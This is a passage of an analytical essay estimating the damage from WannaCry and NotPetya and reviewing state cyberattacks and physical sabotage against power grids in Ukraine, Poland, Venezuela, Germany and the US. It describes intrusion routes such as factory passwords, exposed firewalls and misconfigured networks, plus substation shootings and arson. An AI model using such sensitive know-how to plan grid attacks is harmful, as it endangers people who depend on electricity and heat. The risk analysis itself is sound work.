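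This estimate could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to rivals or took place later, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti tried another method as a check. Ukraine's finance minister had said the attack cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, or about $560 million. They divided this by 500,000 infections to get about $1,100 each, scaled that up for richer countries, and arrived at $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called all such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study and settle on roughly $10 billion.

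They had no global study of WannaCry. For an upper bound, they assumed that each of the 230,000 infections cost about $17,000, as much as a NotPetya infection, which gives $4 billion. WannaCry did less damage to each computer, so the true figure should be lower. They then extrapolated from a study that put losses at English hospitals at about £6 million. Extending this to the rest of the NHS and then to the world gives around $1 billion, but they have little confidence in the assumptions this required.

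The British government estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, about fifteen times the hospital study's estimate. If the world economy had suffered in proportion, WannaCry would have cost as much as $68 billion. That is very unlikely, because the NHS was hit unusually hard, but it shows how much the global estimate depends on the starting figure. The $1–4 billion range is best read as meaning that WannaCry cost billions, and probably less than NotPetya.

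### If nobody had found the kill switch

Before encrypting a machine, WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page. If it did, the worm left the files alone. About seven hours into the attack, Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. It is unclear why the makers included this kill switch. They may have wanted some control over the worm, or they may have released it before finishing it.

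Before then, the number of infections was doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued, the number after *t* more hours would have been

230,000 × 2^(*t*/1.2).

Two more hours would have brought the number of infections to about 730,000. In just under 13 hours the formula reaches 400 million, every machine that was running a vulnerable version of Windows. Halstead and Righetti assume here that the first 230,000 infections cost roughly $2 billion, which would put the total at about $3.5 trillion, or more than 4 per cent of the world's annual output. They consider this total far too high, and use the calculation mainly to show how quickly the numbers grow.

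One reason is that a worm runs out of new victims. Once it has infected half the vulnerable machines, half of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. A standard model multiplies the growth rate by the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected, which produces an S-shaped curve. The table compares the two models, starting from 230,000 infections and assuming none of the 400 million machines had the patch.

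| Extra hours | Constant doubling | Growth that slows as victims run out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 730,000 | 730,000 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 8 | 23 million | 22 million |
| 12 | 236 million | 148 million |
| 16 | 2.4 billion (impossible) | 342 million |

So a shortage of victims would have made almost no difference for the first eight hours. Patches and people's reactions would have mattered sooner. Many owners had installed Microsoft's patch, so the real pool of victims was smaller than 400 million. As news of the attack spread, people would also have disconnected and patched their machines. Kryptos Logic, a security company, claimed that the kill switch prevented 14–16 million infections, though that figure counts some machines more than once. The company thought that tens of millions of computers could have been infected without the kill switch.

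The doubling time is also uncertain. Growing from one machine to 230,000 takes nearly 18 doublings. At 1.2 hours each, that would take 21 hours, but the worm took seven. Either it spread faster at first, or its makers started it on thousands of machines at once. In both cases, the rate late in the attack may not predict how the worm would have spread afterward.

Costs would also have grown more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. Technicians who have worked out how to clean one machine can use the same method on many others. Halstead and Righetti think that defenders' response makes damage above $200 billion less plausible, and that the slower growth in costs makes even $100 billion less plausible.

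Halstead and Righetti also considered what NotPetya might have cost if it had spread worldwide. If the whole world had lost the same share of GDP as Ukraine, the cost would have been $408 billion. If the worm had destroyed 5 per cent of the world's two billion computers, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, not counting lost business. (They give $25 billion, which seems to be an arithmetical error.)

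Their final comparison is with three scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, in which ransomware spreads through companies by email. The estimated damage ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion, with perhaps 30 to 73 million computers encrypted. The mildest scenario is the closest to WannaCry and is the main support for a worst case of about $100 billion. They chose that figure by judgement rather than calculation, and it applies to 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected, and defences have improved since.

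### Keeping a dangerous tool secret

As far as anyone knows, the NSA's restrictions on EternalBlue protected other people's computers for about five years. The agency had strict rules about which targets its staff could attack, but these didn't help once someone had copied the code. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had allegedly taken home almost the entire library of hacking tools. The Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to his, though it is unclear whether the group got them from him. Companies that keep their most capable AI models to themselves run a similar risk that someone will steal the weights, the trained parameters that make a model work.

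After the theft, the NSA could not get EternalBlue back. It could only help make it useless, and it was slow to do so. It discovered the breach in the summer of 2016, but Microsoft did not release a patch until March 2017. The patch still came out a month before the exploit was published, and it probably prevented a much larger disaster, but it did not stop WannaCry 59 days after its release or NotPetya after 105 days. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch, though this varied widely between programs. Task & Purpose quotes a 2019 New York Times report that state hackers in China had since picked up EternalBlue too.

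### Should states keep vulnerabilities secret?

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for hoarding software flaws. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compares the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Smith wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft had an obvious interest in directing attention to the NSA, since the flaw was in its own product, but Smith accepted that the company had the "first responsibility" for security. The American Civil Liberties Union also criticised the NSA. So did Vladimir Putin, six weeks before Russian hackers released NotPetya, which used the same exploit.

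Intelligence officials replied that they need such flaws to do their work. Former employees told the Post that the intelligence from EternalBlue was "unreal". Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", because other countries would keep using theirs. He also dismissed the idea that disclosure would make everything safe. WannaCry is evidence for this last point, because most of its victims could have installed a patch but hadn't.

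Officials also said that they disclose most of the flaws they find. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites a figure of 91 per cent from the NSA's director, Michael Rogers. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agency has most reason to keep the powerful flaws, and one like EternalBlue can do more damage than a hundred minor ones. Samir Jain, a former White House official, told the Post that a flaw in widely used software gives spies access to more targets but also exposes more people if someone else learns of it.

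Since 2014 the White House had run a process in which several agencies weighed these considerations case by case. According to Schneier, they asked how much risk an unpatched flaw posed and how badly they needed the intelligence it might provide. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the process had worked for EternalBlue, since Microsoft had a patch ready before the leak. In his view the failure was that no senior official told the public how urgent it was to install the patch. Critics answered that having a patch in time was luck. If the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit in 2014, when the American military had not yet updated many of its own vulnerable machines, there might have been no patch.

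The strongest argument for disclosure is the NSA's poor record of keeping secrets. It lost a huge number of documents to Edward Snowden in 2013, and three years later discovered that it had lost its hacking tools. Keith Alexander, who ran the agency until 2014, defended its general approach but agreed that it had to protect these tools much better. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to consider both the chance of losing control of it and the harm that would follow. Even a 10 per cent chance of another NotPetya has an expected cost of $1 billion, most of which would fall on people outside the government that made the decision.

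Outsiders cannot judge whether the intelligence gathered with EternalBlue was worth that much, because the NSA has not said what it learned. If the agency had reported the flaw in 2012, most computers would have had the patch long before 2017, and WannaCry would have needed another way to spread. Smith's convention would answer the objection about unilateral disarmament if every state obeyed it, but a government can hide an exploit on a single disk, and nobody has proposed a convincing way to check that it has not.

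## Cyberattacks on the power grids of Ukraine, Poland and Venezuela

Sandworm cut off people's electricity twice before it released NotPetya. Governments and security companies generally identify the group as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its alleged members. Its attacks on power grids help test the argument from past misuse because these hackers, unlike most worm authors, clearly wanted to do damage. They also had a state's money and plenty of time. If such a group has managed only short blackouts, a lone amateur would presumably achieve less, at least without a lot of help.

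### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

The 2015 attack began at least six months before the blackout, when staff at Ukrainian electricity companies opened emailed Office documents that installed malware called BlackEnergy. The malware gave Sandworm access to the companies' office networks, which did not control any breakers. The hackers spent the following months stealing passwords, including those that employees used to log in to the control systems remotely, and learning how each company's control software worked.

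On the afternoon of 23 December, they used this. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across a screen and open breaker after breaker, while their own mouse had no effect. The hackers attacked two other regional companies within half an hour. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, says around 230,000 people lost power. Other counts range from 225,000 to 250,000, but some are of customers, so the number of people may have been higher. Sandworm got in with BlackEnergy, but the hackers opened the breakers themselves, with the same software that the operators used every day.

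The hackers also tried to keep the power off. They overwrote the built-in software of the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls and disabled the backup power in two control centres, so the operators there lost power too. Engineers restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, though staff had to operate some equipment manually for months. The undelivered electricity was about 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily consumption. The accidental blackout of August 2003 affected about two hundred times as many people.

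Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv by attacking a single transmission substation north of the city. This time it used malware that opened the breakers by itself. The malware, which ESET named Industroyer, could write valid messages in four of the standard formats, called protocols, that industrial equipment uses to exchange commands. It could therefore order a breaker to open and keep repeating the order. In principle, its makers could reuse it against other substations with similar equipment, and attack many of them at once.

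The outage cut roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption at the time, but engineers restored the supply by hand after about an hour. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* describes the 2016 attack, with good reason, as potentially more harmful than the one a year earlier. Sandworm probably intended much more damage than it caused. The security researcher Joe Slowik later concluded that it had also meant to disable the substation's protective relays. Engineers hurrying to restore power would then have closed the breakers onto unprotected lines, and a surge could have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. That part of the attack failed, apparently because of an elementary mistake in how the code wrote network addresses.

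### Ukraine in 2022

Sandworm tried again in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The group had got into a regional electricity company by February, and it set a new version of its malware, Industroyer2, to run on the evening of 8 April, followed by several wipers, which erase data. ESET reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, thwarted the attack. A Ukrainian official said it would have cut power to two million people if it had worked. Journalists obtained an early official document that described nine substations as temporarily switched off, but Ukrainian officials later called this a mistake.

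An attack in October 2022 did work. According to Mandiant, the security company that investigated it, Sandworm had got into the power company's network around June. On 10 October the group used the power company's own control software to open breakers at its substations, so it didn't need to write malware like Industroyer. Russia launched a large wave of missiles at Ukrainian cities and power plants the same day, but Mandiant could not establish whether Sandworm had timed its attack to match. Two days later the group wiped some of the power company's office computers, possibly to remove traces.

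| Attack | Known preparation | People affected | Duration | Cause of the outage, or why there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three regional companies | At least six months | About 230,000 | One to six hours | Hackers opened breakers through the operators' own controls |
| December 2016, a substation near Kyiv | Several months, perhaps most of a year | No reliable count; a fifth of the city's consumption | About an hour | Industroyer sent commands to open breakers |
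| April 2022, a regional company | At least five weeks | None confirmed | None confirmed | Defenders found Industroyer2 in time |
| October 2022, an unnamed company | About four months | Not public | Not public | Hackers sent commands through the control software |

In 2015 Sandworm prepared for at least a month for every hour of blackout it caused. Preparation times start from the first trace that investigators found, so they may include weeks when the hackers were idle or working on other targets. They also leave out the time spent writing the malware. Even so, none of these attacks was quick to prepare, and only one is known to have cut off power to more than 100,000 people.

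### Poland, 29 December 2025

Ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two plants that supply both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. The attacks came during snowstorms and cold weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares them to arson because the hackers wanted only to destroy and never asked for money. Zero Day's early account dates the attacks to 29 and 30 December, but CERT Polska places them all on the 29th.

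Wind and solar farms feed the grid through small, usually unstaffed substations, which the local grid company can monitor and send commands to remotely. Every affected farm had a firewall that could be reached from the internet and required only a password to get through. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The hackers damaged the controllers that linked the substations to the grid companies, in some cases by loading corrupted software that made them restart endlessly. They also ran a new wiper, which ESET named DynoWiper, on some of the farms' Windows computers. At least part of the attack seems to have been automated.

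The grid companies could no longer monitor or control these farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating power. CERT Polska thinks the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation also, but it reports that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The industrial security company Dragos, which helped respond to the incident in Poland, considers it the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered power producers (*Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*). Such sites are easier targets than a large power station because there are many of them, their owners have less money for security, and they often fall below the size at which regulation applies. They also tend to use the same equipment set up in the same way, so a method that works at one site is likely to work at others. Dragos sells protection against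 such attacks, but CERT Polska's findings support its account. The attack caused no outage, but The Hacker News (2026) quotes Dragos as saying that the hackers disabled key equipment "beyond repair".

The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. An intruder had explored its network between March and July 2025, stolen passwords and taken a particular interest in the industrial control systems, though CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same group. On 29 December the hackers sent DynoWiper to the plant's computers. Antivirus software missed it, but another security program had placed decoy files on the machines and raised an alarm when the wiper began to change them. This stopped the wiping on more than 100 computers. The hackers modified DynoWiper and tried again the same day, without success. ESET found nothing in it that could operate industrial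 equipment, which makes it a much simpler weapon than Industroyer. (For the manufacturing company, an opportunistic target, the hackers had a different wiper, and CERT Polska thinks that a language model wrote most of it.)

The number of people who could have lost power is disputed. British officials said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. Zero Day attributes the same figure to Polish authorities. A Polish minister said at the time that the country had come "very close" to a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska's findings don't support these claims. CERT Polska gives half a million as the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, and the electricity figure probably came from this one. The plant also generates electricity,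 so a successful attack might have reduced the supply, but CERT Polska doesn't estimate by how much. It is also unclear whether wiping the plant's Windows computers would have stopped its boilers.

### The plant that blamed its contractor

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, slightly corrects the first accounts, which said that nothing in Poland had stopped working except communications and some computers. A steam turbine and a water treatment system also shut down early on 29 December at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were working on site, so the plant's managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information.

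Investigators at CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and were suspicious, but they took more than three months to work out what had happened. The hackers had gone from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. A faulty configuration let any device on that network contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had used this route in a real attack before. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the hackers then explored the plant's systems for 11 days, including Christmas Day.

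On the 29th the hackers stopped the programmable logic controllers that ran the turbine and the water treatment, and set new passwords to lock the staff out. The staff erased the controllers and reloaded them from backups, starting while the hackers were still in the network. The stoppage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. This is the only part of the Polish attack known to have interrupted an industrial process.

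If the hackers had attacked only this plant, its managers would probably still be blaming the contractor. Other companies may also have mistaken sabotage for a fault, so the public record of grid attacks is likely incomplete. But the missing cases are probably small, since an attack that blacked out a city would be hard to overlook.

### Who attacked Poland?

ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. The wiper resembles one Sandworm used in Ukraine, the hackers distributed it the way Sandworm usually does, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, its label for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

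CERT Polska reached a different conclusion from different evidence. It traced the hacked servers and routers the attackers had used, which largely matched the equipment of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Western governments link that group to the FSB, a Russian security service separate from the GRU. CERT Polska also compared DynoWiper with Sandworm's older wipers and found the resemblance too slight to prove anything. It could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

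These findings conflict less than they seem to. ESET could not see how the hackers first got in, so it attributes only the wiping to Sandworm and suggests that another group may have done the early work. In 2025 it saw one group break into Ukrainian organisations and then hand them over to Sandworm. But this division of labour doesn't fit CERT Polska's evidence very well, because the equipment that CERT Polska links to the FSB group was used in launching the wipers and damaging a server's disks as well as in the break-in.

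In July 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm. Their attribution agrees with CERT Polska's and not with that of the two companies, although the British announcement gives no evidence. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's condemnation of the unit. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, but the hackers entered through the same kind of wind-farm firewall on the same day. Everyone who has published an attribution blames the Russian state, which matters more than the specific agency for the question of what sort of actor attacks power grids.

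### Caracas, 3 January 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power in the early hours of 3 January 2026, as American special forces arrived to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had largely gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US Cyber Command, Space Command and others had begun "layering different effects" to clear the way. Cyber Daily points out that he did not say what these effects were. A Cyber Command spokesperson told reporters that it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

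American officials have said publicly that Cyber Command took part in the raid, but they have not confirmed that Cyber Command caused the blackout. That claim comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times. According to their account, summarised in *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026), hackers cut the power to most of Caracas for a few minutes, and for up to three days in some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying. Fortune (2026) stated as fact that the blackout came from manipulated control systems and not from bombs or severed lines.

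Photographs and videos from the city make that version very hard to accept. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes, destroyed equipment, leaking oil and fires at at least three substations. AirWars, a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, confirmed where the damage was. Grid engineers and military experts who reviewed the footage told CyberScoop that the physical damage alone could explain the outages. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security company, asked why attackers who planned to shoot at the substations would also need a cyberattack.

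An expert told Axios that only the areas where the operation took place lost power. That rules out one of Venezuela's ordinary blackouts, but either missiles or hacking could have caused the outages. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that there had been no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. Experts in the same article took an outage that long as a sign of physical damage, but the 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted up to six hours without any bombing. A three-day outage, if that report is right, is much better evidence of broken equipment.

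A cyberattack may still have helped. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers could have briefly switched off equipment so that more missiles got through. They could also have spent months studying the grid to learn which substations to hit. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise allows for intelligence gathering, disruption or both, alongside jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines. None of these possibilities has been established.

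Even if the unnamed officials' account is true, the cyberattack would be a modest achievement. Montgomery called the Venezuelan grid an "easy cyber target" that was old, poorly defended and underfunded. He thought the planners probably needed months to find their cyber targets but only days to choose what to bomb.

### Why the effects stayed small

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers a general explanation for results like these. He compares hacking to older forms of subversion, in which a spy gets inside an enemy institution and turns it against its owners. Hackers do this to computer systems. It costs less than force and carries less risk of war, but they have to stay hidden and depend on equipment that belongs to someone else. Maschmeyer argues that this limits three things:

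- speed, which depends on the time between the start of an operation and its effects;
- intensity, which combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are;
- control over the system that the hackers have broken into, and over what happens as a result.

Improving one of these tends to worsen the other two, hence the "trilemma". Hackers who hurry don't have time to learn how a particular substation works, so they can only do crude damage. To hit many places at once, they have to automate the attack, and then they can't correct it when something unexpected happens.

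The grid attacks fit this pattern fairly well. In 2015 Sandworm had good control because people carried out the attack by hand, but it needed many months to cut power to a small part of the country for a few hours. In 2016 it automated the attack and aimed for far more serious damage, but a mistake in the code spoiled the attack. NotPetya spread on an enormous scale, but Sandworm lost control of it. In Poland the hackers reached more than 30 sites in a day but had only a shallow effect at nearly all of them. The exception was the small heating plant, which they had spent 11 days exploring.

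Slow preparation also gives defenders time. In an interview with Maschmeyer, the German podcast Percepticon uses the example of blackouts, which hackers can cause, but only very slowly, so countermeasures may stop them first. Defenders stopped Industroyer2 in roughly this way.

Maschmeyer tested his theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. He considers this a demanding test because if any state could gain a large advantage from hacking, a leading cyber power should have gained one against a much weaker neighbour. However, five operations by one country, several by the same group, are a small sample. The Polish attack came four years after his article and also fits the theory, which counts in its favour. But he claims only that the three properties "tend" to trade off, so a single fast, severe and well-controlled attack would not refute him.

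In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer leaves out several key factors when he concludes that hacking has limited use. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies wherever hackers rely on secret exploitation, and that they become less effective as their goals become more important and urgent.

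Maschmeyer's theory explains why hacking rarely gets a state what it wants, and it applies less well to malicious actors in general. A state usually needs control, because it wants to harm one country without harming its own companies or allies. Someone who only wants to destroy things doesn't need control, so the trilemma constrains them less. It would also constrain everyone less if software could do the months of reconnaissance. In either case, the attacker would still need to understand the equipment well enough to do lasting harm, which Sandworm failed to do in 2016.

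A simpler reason the power came back in Ukraine is that staff could operate the breakers by hand, which the hackers had left intact. In Poland, the heating plant's staff had backups of their controllers' programs. This protection depends on local circumstances. The Ukrainian companies had older equipment and enough people who knew how to run it without computers. A more automated grid with fewer staff might take longer to recover.

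Fear of retaliation may also hold states back. A long winter blackout in Poland could kill people, and Poland is a member of NATO, so Russia would have had to consider the risk of a military response. The response to the actual attack, which caused no blackout, was mild. Seven months later, Britain and the EU imposed sanctions on more than 30 people and organisations, in a package that also dealt with election interference and stolen passwords. This suggests that a government can go quite far without serious punishment as long as the power stays on, but it doesn't show that a blackout would have met an equally mild response.

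### Volt Typhoon and the case for restraint

The evidence so far suggests that hackers find it hard to cause large blackouts, but some security officials think the states most able to cause them are saving the ability for a war. Their main example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group. In February 2024, American agencies announced that the group had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It was in the network of one small public utility in Massachusetts for about 300 days.

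These networks held little that a spy would want, so the agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. China denies involvement, and nobody has publicly linked the group to a power cut. On this view, states have chosen not to cause large blackouts, so the lack of them is no more reassuring than the lack of nuclear attacks since 1945. Russian groups may be making similar preparations. According to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, Dragos has seen the groups behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks scanning industrial devices in the United States, though it adds that scanning does not mean an attack is imminent.

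Volt Typhoon's patience is good evidence of restraint but weaker evidence of what it could do. The agencies mostly found it in office networks, from which it might be able to move into control systems. Making that move is difficult, and so is causing a long outage afterwards. The hackers in Poland controlled the firewalls at 30 sites but did not interrupt generation at any of them. The American grid is also run by many separate companies with different equipment, so access to some of them would not be enough to cause a national blackout. Estimates of the cost of a much larger attack, such as a $100 billion scenario, have to assume that the attackers solve these problems in many places at once.

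Ukraine is the strongest evidence against the view that states could do far more damage with cyberattacks if they chose to. After February 2022, Russia had little reason to hold back. It wanted the Ukrainian grid to fail and fired many expensive missiles at it. In November 2022, President Zelensky said that the strikes had left more than ten million people without power, over forty times as many as the 2015 cyberattack. If Sandworm could have caused the same outages with a cyberattack, Russia would probably not have needed the missiles. China may be more capable or better prepared than Russia, but outsiders cannot measure an ability that it has not used.

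Restraint can also end without much warning. The group that CERT Polska connects with the Polish attack had spied on energy companies, including some in the United States, for more than a decade, and nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by it before. If the attribution is right, the group moved from spying to sabotage in December 2025, damaging controllers and briefly stopping a turbine. It may have meant the attack as a warning and kept its better tools in reserve.

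## Physical attacks on the grid by individuals and small groups

Sandworm's record suggests that a lone amateur would find it very hard to black out a city by hacking, but attackers can also damage a grid physically. On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in the south-west of Berlin. They cut off about 45,000 households (some 100,000 people), more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*. RTÉ (2026) reported that many residents spent more than four days without electricity or heating in freezing weather. It was the city's longest outage since the Second World War.

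Measured in person-hours without power, the Berlin blackout was bigger than the one Sandworm caused in Ukraine in 2015. The Ukraine attack cut off about 230,000 people for six hours at most, or no more than 1.4 million person-hours. Three days after the Berlin fire, about 24,700 households still had no power (DW, 2026). At 2.2 people per household, those homes alone account for nearly 4 million person-hours. A few people with no known hacking skill therefore did more lasting harm than a military intelligence unit that had prepared for at least six months.

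### Arson and sabotage in Germany

A far-left group called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed the January attack and said its target was "the fossil fuel economy". The authorities consider the claim authentic, and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. In June the federal prosecutor general, Jens Rommel, said the attackers had left few traces. He couldn't tell whether Vulkangruppe was one fixed group or a name that different people used for single attacks. A reward of one million euros had brought in more than a hundred tips but apparently no strong lead, according to Reuters' *Schwierige Ermittlungen nach Brandanschlag auf Berliner Stromnetz* (2026). A month later, Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) reported that investigators had identified suspects, but it was a tabloid article that relied on another newspaper.

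An earlier fire, on 9 September 2025, cut power to about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses in the south-east of the city, some for about 60 hours. An anonymous letter described it as an attack on a technology park and its companies, which worked in fields such as robotics, space and weapons. Police searched homes in several cities and seized the phones of two men and two women. A year later, police were still investigating all four, who were contesting the seizures in court, according to dpa-AFX's *Ermittlungen dauern an* (2026).

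In both cases, the people who claimed the attack named an industry as their enemy, and the harm to households seems to have been incidental. But anyone who burns a cable that supplies tens of thousands of homes can foresee that those homes will lose power. These attackers are malicious actors because they accepted that harm, even if they didn't seek it.

On 8 September 2026, German police arrested a man whom they suspect of attacking or trying to attack grid equipment in three German states during the previous week. Senior security officials had at first said that they could not rule out a foreign power, according to Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Then a letter claiming responsibility arrived, and police said that the sender's identity "was obvious", according to Mediafax's *Un activist climatic extremist a fost arestat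 pentru sabotarea instalațiilor electrice*. Lidovky.cz's *Zadržený sabotér v Německu plánoval útoky na více než 160 cílů* reports that 1,700 officers searched for the man, a 48-year-old opponent of fossil fuels, and that he had planned to attack more than 160 targets. A state interior minister said that he apparently wanted to destabilise the grid and cause a blackout. No court has yet tested these claims.

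The attacks temporarily took 4.2 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity offline in western Germany, and one power station unit in the east, according to *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks* (Wehrmann, 2026). Other power stations made up for this large loss of generation, so there was no blackout.

### Two shootings and a burglary in the United States

In April 2013 someone fired a rifle at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Repairs cost $15.4 million, but nobody lost power, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2014). The head of the federal energy regulator called the shooting domestic terrorism, but ABC7 News' *PG&E announces $250K reward for substation sabatoge info* reported that the FBI had no sign of terrorism. According to Utility Dive, the FBI thought the attacker was most likely a disgruntled former employee, because no group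 had claimed the attack and investigators had found no political agenda. This is weak evidence, since someone with a political aim may also prefer to stay quiet. The substation's owner offered a $250,000 reward and committed $100 million to protecting its important sites. Thieves later got into the same substation and stole construction tools. Nobody has been arrested for the shooting.

The shootings in Moore County, North Carolina, on 3 December 2022 had much worse effects. More than 45,000 customers lost power after attackers shot at two substations, and the power company finished its repairs four days later, according to WFDD's *Power restored to North Carolina county affected by shooting* (2022). Karin Zoanelli, an 87-year-old who used an oxygen machine at home, died after it lost power. The medical examiner classified her death as a homicide, according to Sandhills Sentinel's *Sheriff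 says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active*. The authorities offered rewards of up to $100,000, but investigators still had no new leads three years later, according to George's *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* (2025). The motive is unknown, though many people assume that right-wing extremists were responsible.

Three weeks after the Moore County attack, Matthew Greenwood and Jeremy Crahan damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, on Christmas Day. One of them told federal agents that they had cut the power so that they could empty a local business's cash register, according to Michigan Public (2023). CBS News reported that more than 14,000 customers lost power, while The Columbian reported more than 30,000. The FBI traced both men through phone records. The U.S. Department of Justice said they were looking for ways to cause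 more outages and burgle more businesses when police arrested them.

A judge sentenced Crahan to 18 months in prison and Greenwood to three years' probation, including a year of home confinement. They also had to pay $235,699 for the damage, according to KUOW's *Pierce County power-grid attacker sentenced to federal prison*. Their case is good evidence that people will black out thousands of homes for a small, ordinary gain. It is little evidence of a wish to destroy, since they wanted the money in a cash register and the blackout was a means of getting it.

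### The plot against Baltimore

Brandon Russell and Sarah Beth Clendaniel conspired to destroy the Baltimore region's power grid. Russell, who founded a neo-Nazi group and lived in Florida, recruited Clendaniel, who lived near Baltimore. She chose five substations, and the pair hoped for a "cascading failure" that would cause more than $75 million in losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Sentenced to 20 Years for Racist Plot Targeting Power Grid* (2025). Clendaniel wanted to "completely destroy" the city to further her white supremacist beliefs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Sentenced for Conspiring to Destroy the Baltimore Region Power Grid*.

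Clendaniel and Russell both discussed the plan with an FBI informant, according to the criminal complaint, and agents arrested them in February 2023 before anyone had lost power. Clendaniel was sentenced to 18 years in prison and Russell to 20, each more than ten times Crahan's sentence for attacks that took place. Russell's lawyers argued that he was less to blame than Clendaniel, who was to carry out the attack. The judge disagreed, calling Russell "the brains of the operation" and saying he was willing to "work through the hands of others", according to The Baltimore Banner.

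The idea behind the plot is accelerationism, the belief that violence can hasten social collapse and that collapse would be good. Humpal (2026), in *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, describes neo-Nazi networks that have shared guides to attacking the grid since the 2010s, and says that later plotters treated the Metcalf shooting as a template. So some people would black out a city, as an end in itself or as a step towards something worse, but it is unclear how many.

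### What the American counts include

American power companies must report attacks and other disturbances to the Department of Energy. They reported 163 incidents of vandalism, physical attack, suspicious activity or sabotage in 2022, up from 91 in 2021, according to *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (Axios, 2023). For 2023, *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) gives a total of 185, and *Grid Security* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2024) gives at least 175.

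Very few of these incidents resemble Moore County. The count includes threats and suspicious behaviour that caused no damage. Manny Cancel, who ran the power industry's centre for sharing security information, told WSOC-TV that the "overwhelming majority" were petty vandalism and theft, particularly of copper. The labels don't help separate the serious cases, because Duke Energy reported the Moore County shootings as "vandalism" rather than a "physical attack".

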